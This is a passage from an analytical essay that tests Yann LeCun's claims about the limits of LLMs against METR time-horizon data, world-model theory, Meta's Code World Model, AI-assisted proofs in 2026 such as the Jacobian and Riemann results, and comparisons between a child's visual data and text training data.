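These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that errors are unrecoverable. If an agent writes a million tokens during a 12-hour task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies only one fatal error in about 1.4 million tokens. The agent much more likely makes many mistakes and repairs most of them. METR describes a typical task of several hours as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

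METR's results also show that failures are concentrated in particular tasks, whereas LeCun's formula assumes they are spread evenly. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the outcome depended only on length and chance, six attempts at such a task would all end the same way only about 5% of the time. The outcome therefore depends mainly on which task it is. This counts against the argument from accumulating errors, but it fits LeCun's complaint that LLMs are brilliant at some things and fail at others that seem equally difficult.

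The tasks are also some evidence against the retrieval claim. According to METR (2026), about 85% of an earlier set were private, and most models had similar horizons with or without the public ones. But leaving out the public tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, which METR traces to high, seemingly legitimate scores on one group of tasks. The models can't have memorized solutions to the private tasks, though these tasks may resemble public code, which would let the models reuse known methods.

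### What a time horizon leaves out

METR (2026) stresses that a horizon of 12 hours is the amount of human labour an agent can replace half the time, not how long the agent works alone. Agents usually finish much faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because they don't depend on each other.

The numbers are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that there are few very long tasks and that METR often has to guess how long people would need for them. METR called measurements above 16 hours on its older tasks unreliable, which is one reason it needed new ones.

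An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that treating the human times in various ways changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. Another, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth is real, but I wouldn't rely on any single horizon estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two.

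A larger problem is that METR's standard tasks are unusually tidy. They come with full instructions, a computer can score them, and they require no knowledge of a particular company or code base. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result. Newsroom America reports that in METR's newer tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

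*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that people extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's. Those extrapolations use a general index of AI ability, so part of the gap may come from the index and not from METR's measurements. Even so, a gap this large suggests that success on well-defined tasks carries over poorly to ordinary work.

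LeCun could explain the gap by the lack of a world model. An agent that can't foresee results would need a quick and reliable signal that something has gone wrong, which it gets from testing code but not from designing a useful experiment. A simpler explanation is that developers have done much more reinforcement learning on code than on tasks that require judgment, because it works best where a computer can check the answer. The horizons don't show which explanation is right, because they measure whether the agent finished, not whether it predicted anything along the way.

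### Does a capable agent need a world model?

Richens and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. This model gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another state, so it is a transition model in LeCun's sense. Their proof includes a way to work out these probabilities just by watching which goals the agent chooses to pursue.

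Suppose a worn lift responds to "up" only 70% of the time. To win, an agent must first either ring a bell or switch on a light. If it rings the bell, it wins if ten presses of "up" from floor 2 move the lift at most $r$ times. If it switches on the light, it wins if they move the lift more than $r$ times. For $r = 6$, a good agent switches on the light, because the lift has a 65% chance of moving more than six times. For $r = 7$, it rings the bell, because the lift has a 62% chance of moving at most seven times. From this switch between 6 and 7, we can infer that the agent acts as if the button works about 70% of the time. With 1,000 presses instead of ten, the same method would give the probability to within about 0.1 percentage points, as long as the agent always chose the better option.

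An agent that had learned only a fixed habit, such as always ringing the bell, would lose many of these games. To do well on all of them, an agent has to vary its choices with the true probabilities, so those choices contain the same information as a world model.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see the current state, that the rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on every goal in a large family, including long chains of subgoals. An agent that is good only at goals one step away doesn't need a model of the environment.

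LLM agents don't clearly meet these conditions. An agent that repairs software sees only a few files at a time, not the whole state of the computer. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) deals with this problem by extending the result to agents that see only part of their environment. But the theorem also requires competence across the whole family of goals, and GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its horizon. An agent can finish many useful tasks without being general in the sense of the proof. It may contain an accurate model of the situations it handles well but not of the others.

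The theorem also doesn't show that an agent looks ahead. An observer can calculate the probabilities from the agent's choices, but the agent might never use them in that form. So the theorem doesn't prove that today's LLMs plan. It supports LeCun's view that a general agent needs a world model, but not the claim that LLMs can't have one, because the proof doesn't depend on how the agent is built or trained.

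### An LLM trained on running programs

Meta built an LLM with an explicit transition model while LeCun was still its chief AI scientist. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes this model, the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters. LLMs ordinarily learn about programs mostly from their text, but Meta's team also trained this one on records of programs running, because they thought the text alone taught a model too little about what code does.

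For example, this short program adds the numbers from 3 down to 1:

```
total = 0
n = 3
while n > 0:
    total = total + n
    n = n - 1
```

Here are the first four steps inside the loop, in LeCun's terms:

| State | Action (the line that runs) | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| total = 0, n = 3 | total = total + n | total = 3, n = 3 |
| total = 3, n = 3 | n = n - 1 | total = 3, n = 2 |
| total = 3, n = 2 | total = total + n | total = 5, n = 2 |
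| total = 5, n = 2 | n = n - 1 | total = 5, n = 1 |

A model trained on many such records can simulate a program line by line without running it. The team also used records of agents working in isolated virtual computers, where the actions are commands and edits, and the model learns what the computer returns. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on programming, mathematics and software engineering tasks.

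The Code World Model is an LLM that predicts tokens, and it fits LeCun's definition of a world model, "state, action, next state", almost exactly. So the claim that this kind of network can't hold a transition model is false. For programs, the Code World Model also does what LeCun says any system acting in the digital world must do.

The model is weaker evidence about LLMs in general. Meta's team had to collect special data to teach it what running code does, which fits LeCun's view that ordinary text is not enough. Like the ARC-AGI-3 games, a program has a state that is easy to write down and rules that never change. The team describes the benefits for agents as first steps and the reasoning results as early.

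An agent can often do without such predictions, because it can run the program and check the result. Simulating a long loop token by token also lets errors accumulate, which doesn't happen when the computer runs the loop. Prediction is more valuable when a trial would be slow or irreversible, such as running a command that deletes a company's customer records.

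## Mathematics: from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Open problems in mathematics are the clearest test of LeCun's retrieval claim, because nobody can look up the answers and a computer can often check them. In March 2025 LeCun said that LLMs can't invent solutions to new problems. He made no exception for mathematics, and the results at the time gave him little reason to make one.

### Twenty months of results

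*Proof or Bluff?* (2025), by Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad, which require full proofs. The models were given the problems within hours of their release, before any solutions could enter the training data, and expert judges marked the proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 24% of the marks and every other model got less than 5%. Some models noticed a pattern in a few small cases and then treated it as proved.

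Four months later, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limit. The problems were new, so the models weren't reciting solutions. But olympiad problems are written so that a gifted teenager can solve them with known techniques, and success at them is weak evidence that a model can do research.

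The research results came in 2026:

| Date | Result | Known human help | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Unit distance conjecture disproved | People posed the problem | Nine mathematicians |
| July | Jacobian conjecture disproved | A mathematician suggested the question, another worked with the model | Short calculation, then proof checkers |
| August | New theorem on the zeros of the zeta function | A member of staff posed the problem and guided the work | Mathematicians and Lean |
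| September | Navier–Stokes problem solved, with an outside force | Earlier human work on the method | Lean |
| October | Solutions or progress on 372 problems | Mostly a single prompt for each | Lean for almost half the papers |
| November | Riemann hypothesis proved | Expert guidance throughout | Lean |

The unit distance conjecture concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly 1 apart. If all sides have length 1, the four corners of a square form four such pairs, and the four corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side form five. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the largest possible number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved this. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls it the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM had resolved.

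The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that it had used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Millennium Prize problem about them, as Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* reports. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make a fluid's speed infinite in a finite time. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove the stronger result that a fluid's speed can become infinite in a finite time without an outside force.

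On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

In late November, after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI announced proofs of a 1979 conjecture by Leslie Valiant within hours of each other, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The conjecture concerns square tables of numbers. For a table with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the *permanent* is $ad + bc$. A computer can find the determinant of a large table quickly, and the proofs show that no comparably fast formula exists for the permanent. The more famous question of whether P equals NP is still open.

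### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian counterexample is short enough to check by hand. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, is about maps that send each point to a new point by means of polynomials. For example, the map

$$(x, y) \to (x + y^2,\; y)$$

is easy to undo. If the new point is $(u, v)$, the old one was $(u - v^2, v)$, so another polynomial map reverses the first. A map that squares $x$ can't be undone, because it sends both 2 and −2 to 4.

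The *Jacobian determinant* of a map is the factor by which it stretches volumes near each point, with a minus sign if it reverses orientation, as a mirror does. If the factor is zero at some point, the map flattens space there and can't have a polynomial inverse. The conjecture was that if the factor is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, and so never sends two points to the same place.

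On 20 July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions:

$$u = (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)$$

$$v = y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy)$$

$$w = 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z$$

These three points all go to $(0, 2, 0)$:

| $(x, y, z)$ | $1 + xy$ | $u$ | $v$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1, 5)$ | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 + 3 = 2 | 2 + 3 − 5 = 0 |
| $(-1, 2, 8)$ | −1 | −8 + 8 = 0 | 2 − 24 + 24 = 2 | −2 − 6 + 8 = 0 |
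| $(0, 2, -16)$ | 1 | −16 + 16 = 0 | 2 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0 |

So the map has no inverse. It remains to show that its Jacobian determinant is constant. Multiplying out all nine derivatives is tedious, but a substitution makes it quick. Where $x$ is not zero, let $q = 1/x$ and $r = y + 1/x$. The formulas become

$$u = r^2 + rq - wr^3, \qquad v = 4r + 2q - 3wr^2.$$

Going from $(x, y, z)$ to $(r, q, w)$ multiplies volumes by $-x$. Going from $(r, q, w)$ to $(u, v, w)$ multiplies them by

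$$2(2r + q - 3wr^2) - r(4 - 6wr) = 2q = \frac{2}{x}.$$

The product is −2 at every point where $x \neq 0$. The determinant is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so it must also be −2 where $x = 0$.

The same substitution shows why the map fails to have an inverse. Eliminating $q$ gives

$$wr^3 - 2r^2 + vr - 2u = 0,$$

so finding the points that go to a given $(u, v, w)$ amounts to solving a cubic equation. A typical cubic has three different roots, and each gives a different point.

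*Jacobian conjecture solution*, written by a mathematician on Quantum Calculus, gives a few lines of code that check the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, a proof checker independent of Lean, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

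The model is unlikely to have found the map by trying possibilities at random. General polynomials of the same degrees as $u$, $v$ and $w$ (7, 6 and 4) have 239 coefficients in total, and requiring a constant determinant puts up to 679 conditions on them. The mathematician Terence Tao made a similar comparison in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and concluded that the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

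A search that used the map's symmetry would be much easier. If you divide $x$ by some number and multiply $y$ by it and $z$ by its square, then $u$, $v$ and $w$ are each multiplied by a power of that number. Only 20 of the 239 coefficients are compatible with this symmetry. A computer might well find the map by searching over those 20, but someone first has to decide to restrict the search to them. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, likewise show that simple properties explain which terms appear in the map. They don't explain its coefficients, but the cubic equation does much to explain them.

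### What Alpöge and Claude each did for the Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 is about the zeta function, which for large enough $s$ is

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and which mathematicians extend to all complex numbers except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis says that every other zero has real part $\tfrac12$. In terms of prime numbers, it says that they are spread about as evenly as if each number $x$ had a chance of $1/\ln x$ of being prime. For numbers up to a million, this predicts about 78,628 primes, and there are 78,498. The difference of 130 is well below 1,000, the square root of a million, which sets the rough scale of the errors that the hypothesis allows.

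AI models had already made progress on the problem. In August, Jarred Sumner, who works at Anthropic, asked Claude to work on the hypothesis. Claude didn't prove it but found a new theorem about the function's zeros and, according to Anthropic, recommended that a human number theorist check the work. The resulting paper lists Claude as its author and credits it with the argument and its verification. According to the paper, Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and two mathematicians, one of them Alpöge, studied the result afterwards. Aaronson notes that by October, AI had proved that the zeros lie within 3/8 of the line where Riemann expected them.

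In the letter announcing the full proof on 20 November, Alpöge described how he and Claude had divided the work. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the letter in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two quite different ideas that had worked on a simpler "toy" problem, and led Claude to the right setting for the real one. From there, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". The letter's timeline runs from a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October to the proof on 16 November.

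The letter gives one example of Claude's contributions. In a related problem about polynomials, Sergei Stepanov had found a way to limit the number of solutions by counting each one many times. The principle is simple. A polynomial that is zero three times over at $x = 1$ and at $x = 2$ must contain the factors $(x-1)^3(x-2)^3$, so its degree is at least 6. In general, if you can build a non-zero polynomial of degree $D$ that is zero $M$ times over at every solution, there are at most

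$$\frac{D}{M}$$

solutions. To say that a polynomial is zero several times over at a point, you need derivatives, and whole numbers don't have any. Alpöge and Claude replaced this repeated counting with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested how long the chain should be: about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts to study the primes up to $X$. Alpöge writes that tens of such moments occurred and that this one alone would astonish mathematicians.

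This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. According to this account, Alpöge chose the strategy and Claude played an essential part in carrying it out, including making some decisions that an expert found surprising.

### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without an ordinary paper. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, and most of the checking relies on a small core program called the kernel. The next day, the maintainers of Lean and of Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They had to answer four questions.

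**Does the Lean statement express the Riemann hypothesis?** A proof is worthless if someone has defined the zeta function as a function with no zeros, because the hypothesis is then trivially true. Alpöge's theorem uses the definition that experts had already put in Mathlib. In ordinary notation, it says that

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \neq -2, -4, -6, \dots,\quad s \neq 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

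Dozens of people have compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis without errors. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

To check that the proof establishes the intended statement and not a similar one, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

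A bug in Lean's kernel could let a false proof through, and Aaronson points out that past bugs have allowed people to prove that 0 = 1. The maintainers therefore exported the proof as plain data and ran several other checkers on it, written in different programming languages. One of these checkers has been proved unable to accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland records that it took just over three minutes on 64 processor threads.

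Lean checks only the Lean proof, not an English version of it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to its written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the written proof needs to be checked separately.

The Riemann proof soon became much shorter. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that volunteers who tried to delete unused code could remove only about 8%. Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the whole proof in about 76,000 lines. 自由時報's *Claude再推進黎曼猜想研究 1700萬行證明程式碼大幅縮減至7.6萬行* (2026) reports that a computer has verified this version too. Sernau's group also released a longer version with explanations for human readers.

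### Was the answer stored?

The simplest form of the retrieval claim is that the answer was somewhere in the training data. This is very hard to believe for the Jacobian conjecture, because anyone who had written down the map could have confirmed in minutes that it was a counterexample and become famous. Days after the announcement, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. Claude replied that it was still open and that nobody had found a counterexample. We would expect this reply if the answer was new, but it is weak evidence, since a model can fail to recall something it has stored.

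An earlier draft proof complicates the case of the Riemann hypothesis. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo had shown some mathematicians a 940-page draft he had written without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford made it public only hours after the announcement, and within about eight hours readers had reported problems in it. There is no sign that Claude had seen the draft, and a stored copy of a flawed proof would not have passed Lean's checks.

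A few of the hundreds of results will probably turn out to have been published somewhere obscure. That wouldn't be enough to support this form of the claim, because the Jacobian, Navier–Stokes and Riemann results would also have to have been published already.

### Were known methods recombined?

This version of the claim fits the evidence much better. Buckmaster and Alpöge's September work on fluids extended a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The method builds a solution in stages. Each stage adds small ripples that the existing flow amplifies until they dominate, and then the next stage begins (Tao, 2026). Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had made this work with a somewhat rough outside force, and the new arguments, which contain significant AI input, made it work with a perfectly smooth one.

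The Riemann proof also uses much existing mathematics. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that, on a very early look, the proof seems to need the full power of modern work on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to other fields. According to Jay, only 6.6% of the original Lean code belongs to the final argument. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theory that nobody had yet put into Lean.

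But recombining methods on this scale is much more than retrieval. Williams quotes a March 2026 interview, months before the proof, in which Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis was prized partly because solving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two separate areas. Mathematicians win prizes for finding such connections, even though doing so is a recombination of known methods.

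In the October results, the model made progress on one problem in eleven from a single prompt. These may be problems where a standard technique works but no specialist had tried it. Recognizing the right technique and making it work is still more than recall, but it requires much less originality than the Riemann proof.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that LLMs can't make the kind of creative leap that took Einstein from everyday experience to the principles of general relativity. On this view, an LLM may be excellent at deducing the consequences of given principles but unable to come up with the principles themselves. None of the mathematical results directly refutes this, because people chose the questions and the axioms already existed.

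Claude has made a smaller kind of leap. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) contains the transcript of one Claude agent's work in August. Another copy of Claude had told the agent to develop an idea about the zeros of the zeta function. After finding that the idea led nowhere, the agent used the same mathematical object in a different way and reached a result by a route that its instructions hadn't suggested. It worked for three and a half hours without internet access. Anthropic selected this transcript because it ended well, so it shows that such a change of direction is possible but not how often it happens.

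### Did a checker do the work?

The remaining version is that the model produces many candidates, mostly bad, and a checker picks out the good one. LeCun accepts that such combinations work but doesn't count them as pure LLMs. The blog post *Who verifies the verifier?* describes a clear example from Google DeepMind, in which a language model writes a proof in Lean, Lean reports the errors, and the model tries again until none are left. The system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

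Selecting from many attempts can make an enormous difference. Suppose a proof requires 50 decisions in a row, each with ten plausible options, only one of which works. A model that picks the right option 83% of the time completes the proof about once in 11,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts and a perfect checker, it has a 59% chance of success.

The same example shows that the model has to propose good candidates, because a checker only tests whether they are right. A model that chose at random would succeed once in $10^{50}$ attempts, and no number of agents could make up for that. Mathematicians could always easily check a proposed Jacobian counterexample, but for 87 years this didn't help them find one.

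A checker also matters less in some of these cases. The olympiad models wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, which Lean can't check, and people confirmed the unit distance disproof. In the August work, Claude appears to have done much of the selecting itself. Anthropic lists many lines of attack that Claude tried, with verdicts such as "no-go" and "no mechanism", and one side theorem that was sound but not useful. This is search in LeCun's sense. But the agents that propose ideas and the one that directs them are all copies of the same model, so the LLM deserves most of the credit even if the whole system is not a pure LLM.

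In some of these systems, a checker did choose among many candidates. This doesn't support the retrieval claim, because a new proof is still new even if the model failed a thousand times before finding it.

### Does LeCun's exemption concede the point?

LeCun answers that mathematics is a special case because mathematical reasoning consists of manipulating symbols. He said this in May, six months before the Riemann proof, so he didn't make the exception in response to that result. In the same interview, he described intelligence to Gamble as the ability "to solve new problems you've not been trained to solve". The Riemann hypothesis is surely such a problem, even if the model had been trained on many others.

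The exemption contradicts the general claim that the way LLMs work limits them to retrieval. The networks that prove theorems are the same type as those that answer questions about cooking, and both write one token at a time. If this type of network can go beyond retrieval in one field, its failure in another needs a more specific explanation, such as the wrong training data or a lack of feedback. The theorems don't refute LeCun's weaker statement of February 2026, that LLMs are "mostly" retrieval systems except in a few domains, because a few hundred theorems are little evidence of how LLMs answer the billions of ordinary questions people ask.

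It is also doubtful that mathematics is only the manipulation of symbols. A simple program can check a proof that way, but finding a proof requires choosing what to manipulate. In the Jacobian example, the formulas for $u$ and $v$ look arbitrary until you rewrite them in terms of $r$ and $q$, which reduces the problem to a cubic equation. LeCun himself says that much of science is choosing a good representation. We can't tell from the published result whether Claude Fable used the cubic to find the map or found it some other way. But the main step in the Riemann work was to find something among the whole numbers that could play the part of multiplicity, and that is hard to describe as anything other than choosing a representation.

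Marcus has a more useful explanation. He attributes the success to Lean and Mathlib, which took hundreds of people years to build, and to computers' ability to verify proofs. Biology, business and robotics have nothing equivalent. If he is right, LLMs should do worse wherever nobody can easily check an answer, including in subjects made entirely of words. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which fits his explanation better than it fits a division between symbols and the physical world.

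Marcus's argument about human guidance is weaker. Alpöge's letter supports him on the Riemann proof, but human guidance varied widely over the year, and the October results needed very little. Two days after the proof's release, when hardly anyone had had time to read it, Marcus also wrote that nobody had yet reported any new techniques in it. Alpöge's letter does describe new ideas. Marcus also repeated the claim that the proof was 250,000 pages long, a figure that Alpöge later said was a joke.

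### Proof without understanding

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede raise a different objection. In *After Math* (2026), they distinguish two things that people mean by a proof: a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, and an argument that people can grasp, explain to each other and use to discover more. The two used to go together, because nobody could write a long valid proof without understanding its main ideas. AI can now produce the first without the second. They conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not a solution. They make a similar case about the Riemann hypothesis in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*.

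This is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for. Aaronson, who doesn't doubt that the result is important, agrees that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas, and he expects that to take years. It may happen faster. Tao had a readable explanation of the Jacobian example soon after it appeared, and Claude helped cut the Riemann proof to less than half a percent of its original length within a week.

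The objection doesn't support the retrieval claim, though, because whether people understand a proof is a separate question from whether a model copied it. An argument that no expert recognizes is also less likely to have come from an existing paper. The objection is more relevant to what LLMs have yet to show. De Toffoli and Duede point out that mathematicians also invent concepts, ask new questions and build theories that unify separate fields. In the famous cases of 2026, people had asked the questions long before, and Lean could check whether the answers were right.

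## Questions about physical objects

LeCun's best-known example of something a language model can't learn is that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Everyone knows this, but in the 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he said he believed that no text in the world explains it, so even a "GPT 5000" is "never going to learn about this".

He used the example to argue that text contains only a tiny part of what we need to know about the world. He thought it was hopeless to supply the rest by writing down common-sense facts one by one, as the Cyc project had tried for decades.

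The prediction, taken literally, failed within about a year. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, notes that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could reason about such situations "with ease". GPT-4 could also take images, so it isn't a perfect example of a machine trained only on text, but LeCun had said the machine's power would make no difference.

### Why one right answer settles little

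A model could answer this question correctly even if it had learned little about tables. Most of GPT-4's training data dates from September 2021 or earlier, before the interview, but LeCun's words, including the answer, are now on the web, so any later model may have been trained on them. A model that wasn't could still answer correctly, because "it moves with the table" is the obvious way to finish the story.

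A better test is to change the question and see whether the answer changes when it should. Friction makes the object move with the table, and the largest force it can supply is $\mu m g$, where $\mu$ measures how well the surfaces grip, $m$ is the object's mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. To keep up with a table that accelerates at $a$, the object needs a force of $ma$. It therefore stays in place on the table as long as

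$$a \le \mu g.$$

The mass cancels out. With $\mu = 0.4$, the limit is about 3.9 metres per second squared, whether the object is a teacup or a cast-iron pot. These variants of LeCun's question follow from the same physics:

| Change to the question | What happens |
|---|---|
| The object is blue | It still moves with the table |
| The object is twice as heavy | It still moves with the table |
| Someone jerks the table away | The object slides and may fall off |
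| The object is a marble | It lags behind and rolls towards the trailing edge |

A model that has stored one sentence about a pushed table will tend to give the same answer to all four questions. If LeCun is right that models fail on unfamiliar versions of a question, they should make errors in the last two rows.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* used a simple form of this test. It gave a later version of GPT-3 the questions that Marcus had shown GPT-2 getting wrong, and paired each with a similar new one in case OpenAI had added Marcus's questions by hand. It found no sign that OpenAI had done so. But one extra example per question can't show how far the ability extends.

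Psychologists have more systematic materials for testing how people understand everyday objects. In one theory, a causal diagram links an object's form, history and use to what will happen and to what people call the object. An earlier study had tested this theory by giving people stories. When researchers gave the same stories to LLMs, they found evidence of the causal structure in GPT-4's answers but not in GPT-3's. So GPT-4 had learned more about objects than a list of likely sentences, and at least some of that knowledge must be available in text.

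### A child's eyes and the internet's text

LeCun also has a numerical argument. In the version he gave Gamble, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and each eye sends the brain about one byte per second along each of a million nerve fibres. That makes

$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \text{ s} \times 2 \text{ MB/s} \approx 115 \text{ terabytes}.$$

A large LLM trains on perhaps 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or 60 to 90 terabytes at about three bytes per token. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports LeCun's estimate that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text on the internet. That estimate is about right for someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day.

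The result depends heavily on the inputs. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records a version in which each fibre carries ten bytes per second and the child has seen 50 times as much data as the largest LLMs. In Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, the optic nerve carries one megabyte per second in total, which gives the child less data than the LLM:

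| Version | Text | Child's visual data | Child's data ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le | 20 TB | 1,152 TB | 58 |
| Gamble, with 20 to 30 trillion tokens | 60–90 TB | 115 TB | 1.3–1.9 |
| Economist Writing Every Day | 100 TB | 58 TB | 0.6 |

Other estimates put the optic nerve's rate at 1 to 10 megabits per second, which would make 7 to 72 terabytes in the same time. Any of these figures fits LeCun's point that a child takes in, through four years of vision, an amount of data comparable to what would take hundreds of thousands of years to read. But if the two amounts are similar, the comparison can't show that text contains too little data. To show that, LeCun also has to show that text leaves out something important, which the table example was supposed to do.

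Raw bytes are also a poor measure of information. A baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour receives about 7 gigabytes at LeCun's rate, but one photograph and a note that nothing changed would record nearly all of it. Text carries much more information per byte. The sentence "Don't touch the stove, it's hot" can teach a child what they might otherwise learn by getting burned.

According to Le's notes, LeCun replied that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. If every frame of a video were random, there would be nothing to predict. A falling ball's position in one frame can be predicted fairly well from its position in the frame before, and a system that uses this has learned something about falling. This is a good reply to the claim that redundant data are useless, but it doesn't justify counting every redundant byte as if it were new. Text is redundant too, so it isn't clear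 how far compression would change the ratio.

Counting words instead of bytes reverses the comparison. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would hear about 105 million words in four years, and calls this estimate ludicrously high. An LLM trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens has processed at least 140,000 times as many words. Children therefore learn language from far fewer words than LLMs do. This fits LeCun's view that children get much of their knowledge from sources other than language, but it also fits the view that evolution built some of it in.

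People born blind provide a more direct test of whether vision is necessary. In 1981 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke described a girl of two and a half, blind from birth, who learned a few paths between objects in a room and could then walk directly between objects along paths she had never taken. She had a usable map of the room without any of LeCun's 115 terabytes of visual data. Her case shows that spatial understanding doesn't need sight, but she still had touch, hearing and her own movement, so it doesn't show that such understanding can come from text.

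Her case also suggests that what a child does may matter more than how much data the child receives. LeCun makes a similar point about gravity when talking to Manyika. Babies of about eight months will throw toy after toy off a highchair and watch each one fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them because it doesn't. They choose the experiment and see the result. A model can't do that when it trains on web pages or recorded video.

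### What images and video add

The comparison between text and vision has become less relevant as developers have added images, and in some cases video, to the training data of LLMs. LeCun answers that cutting video into tokens and predicting the next frames doesn't work well.

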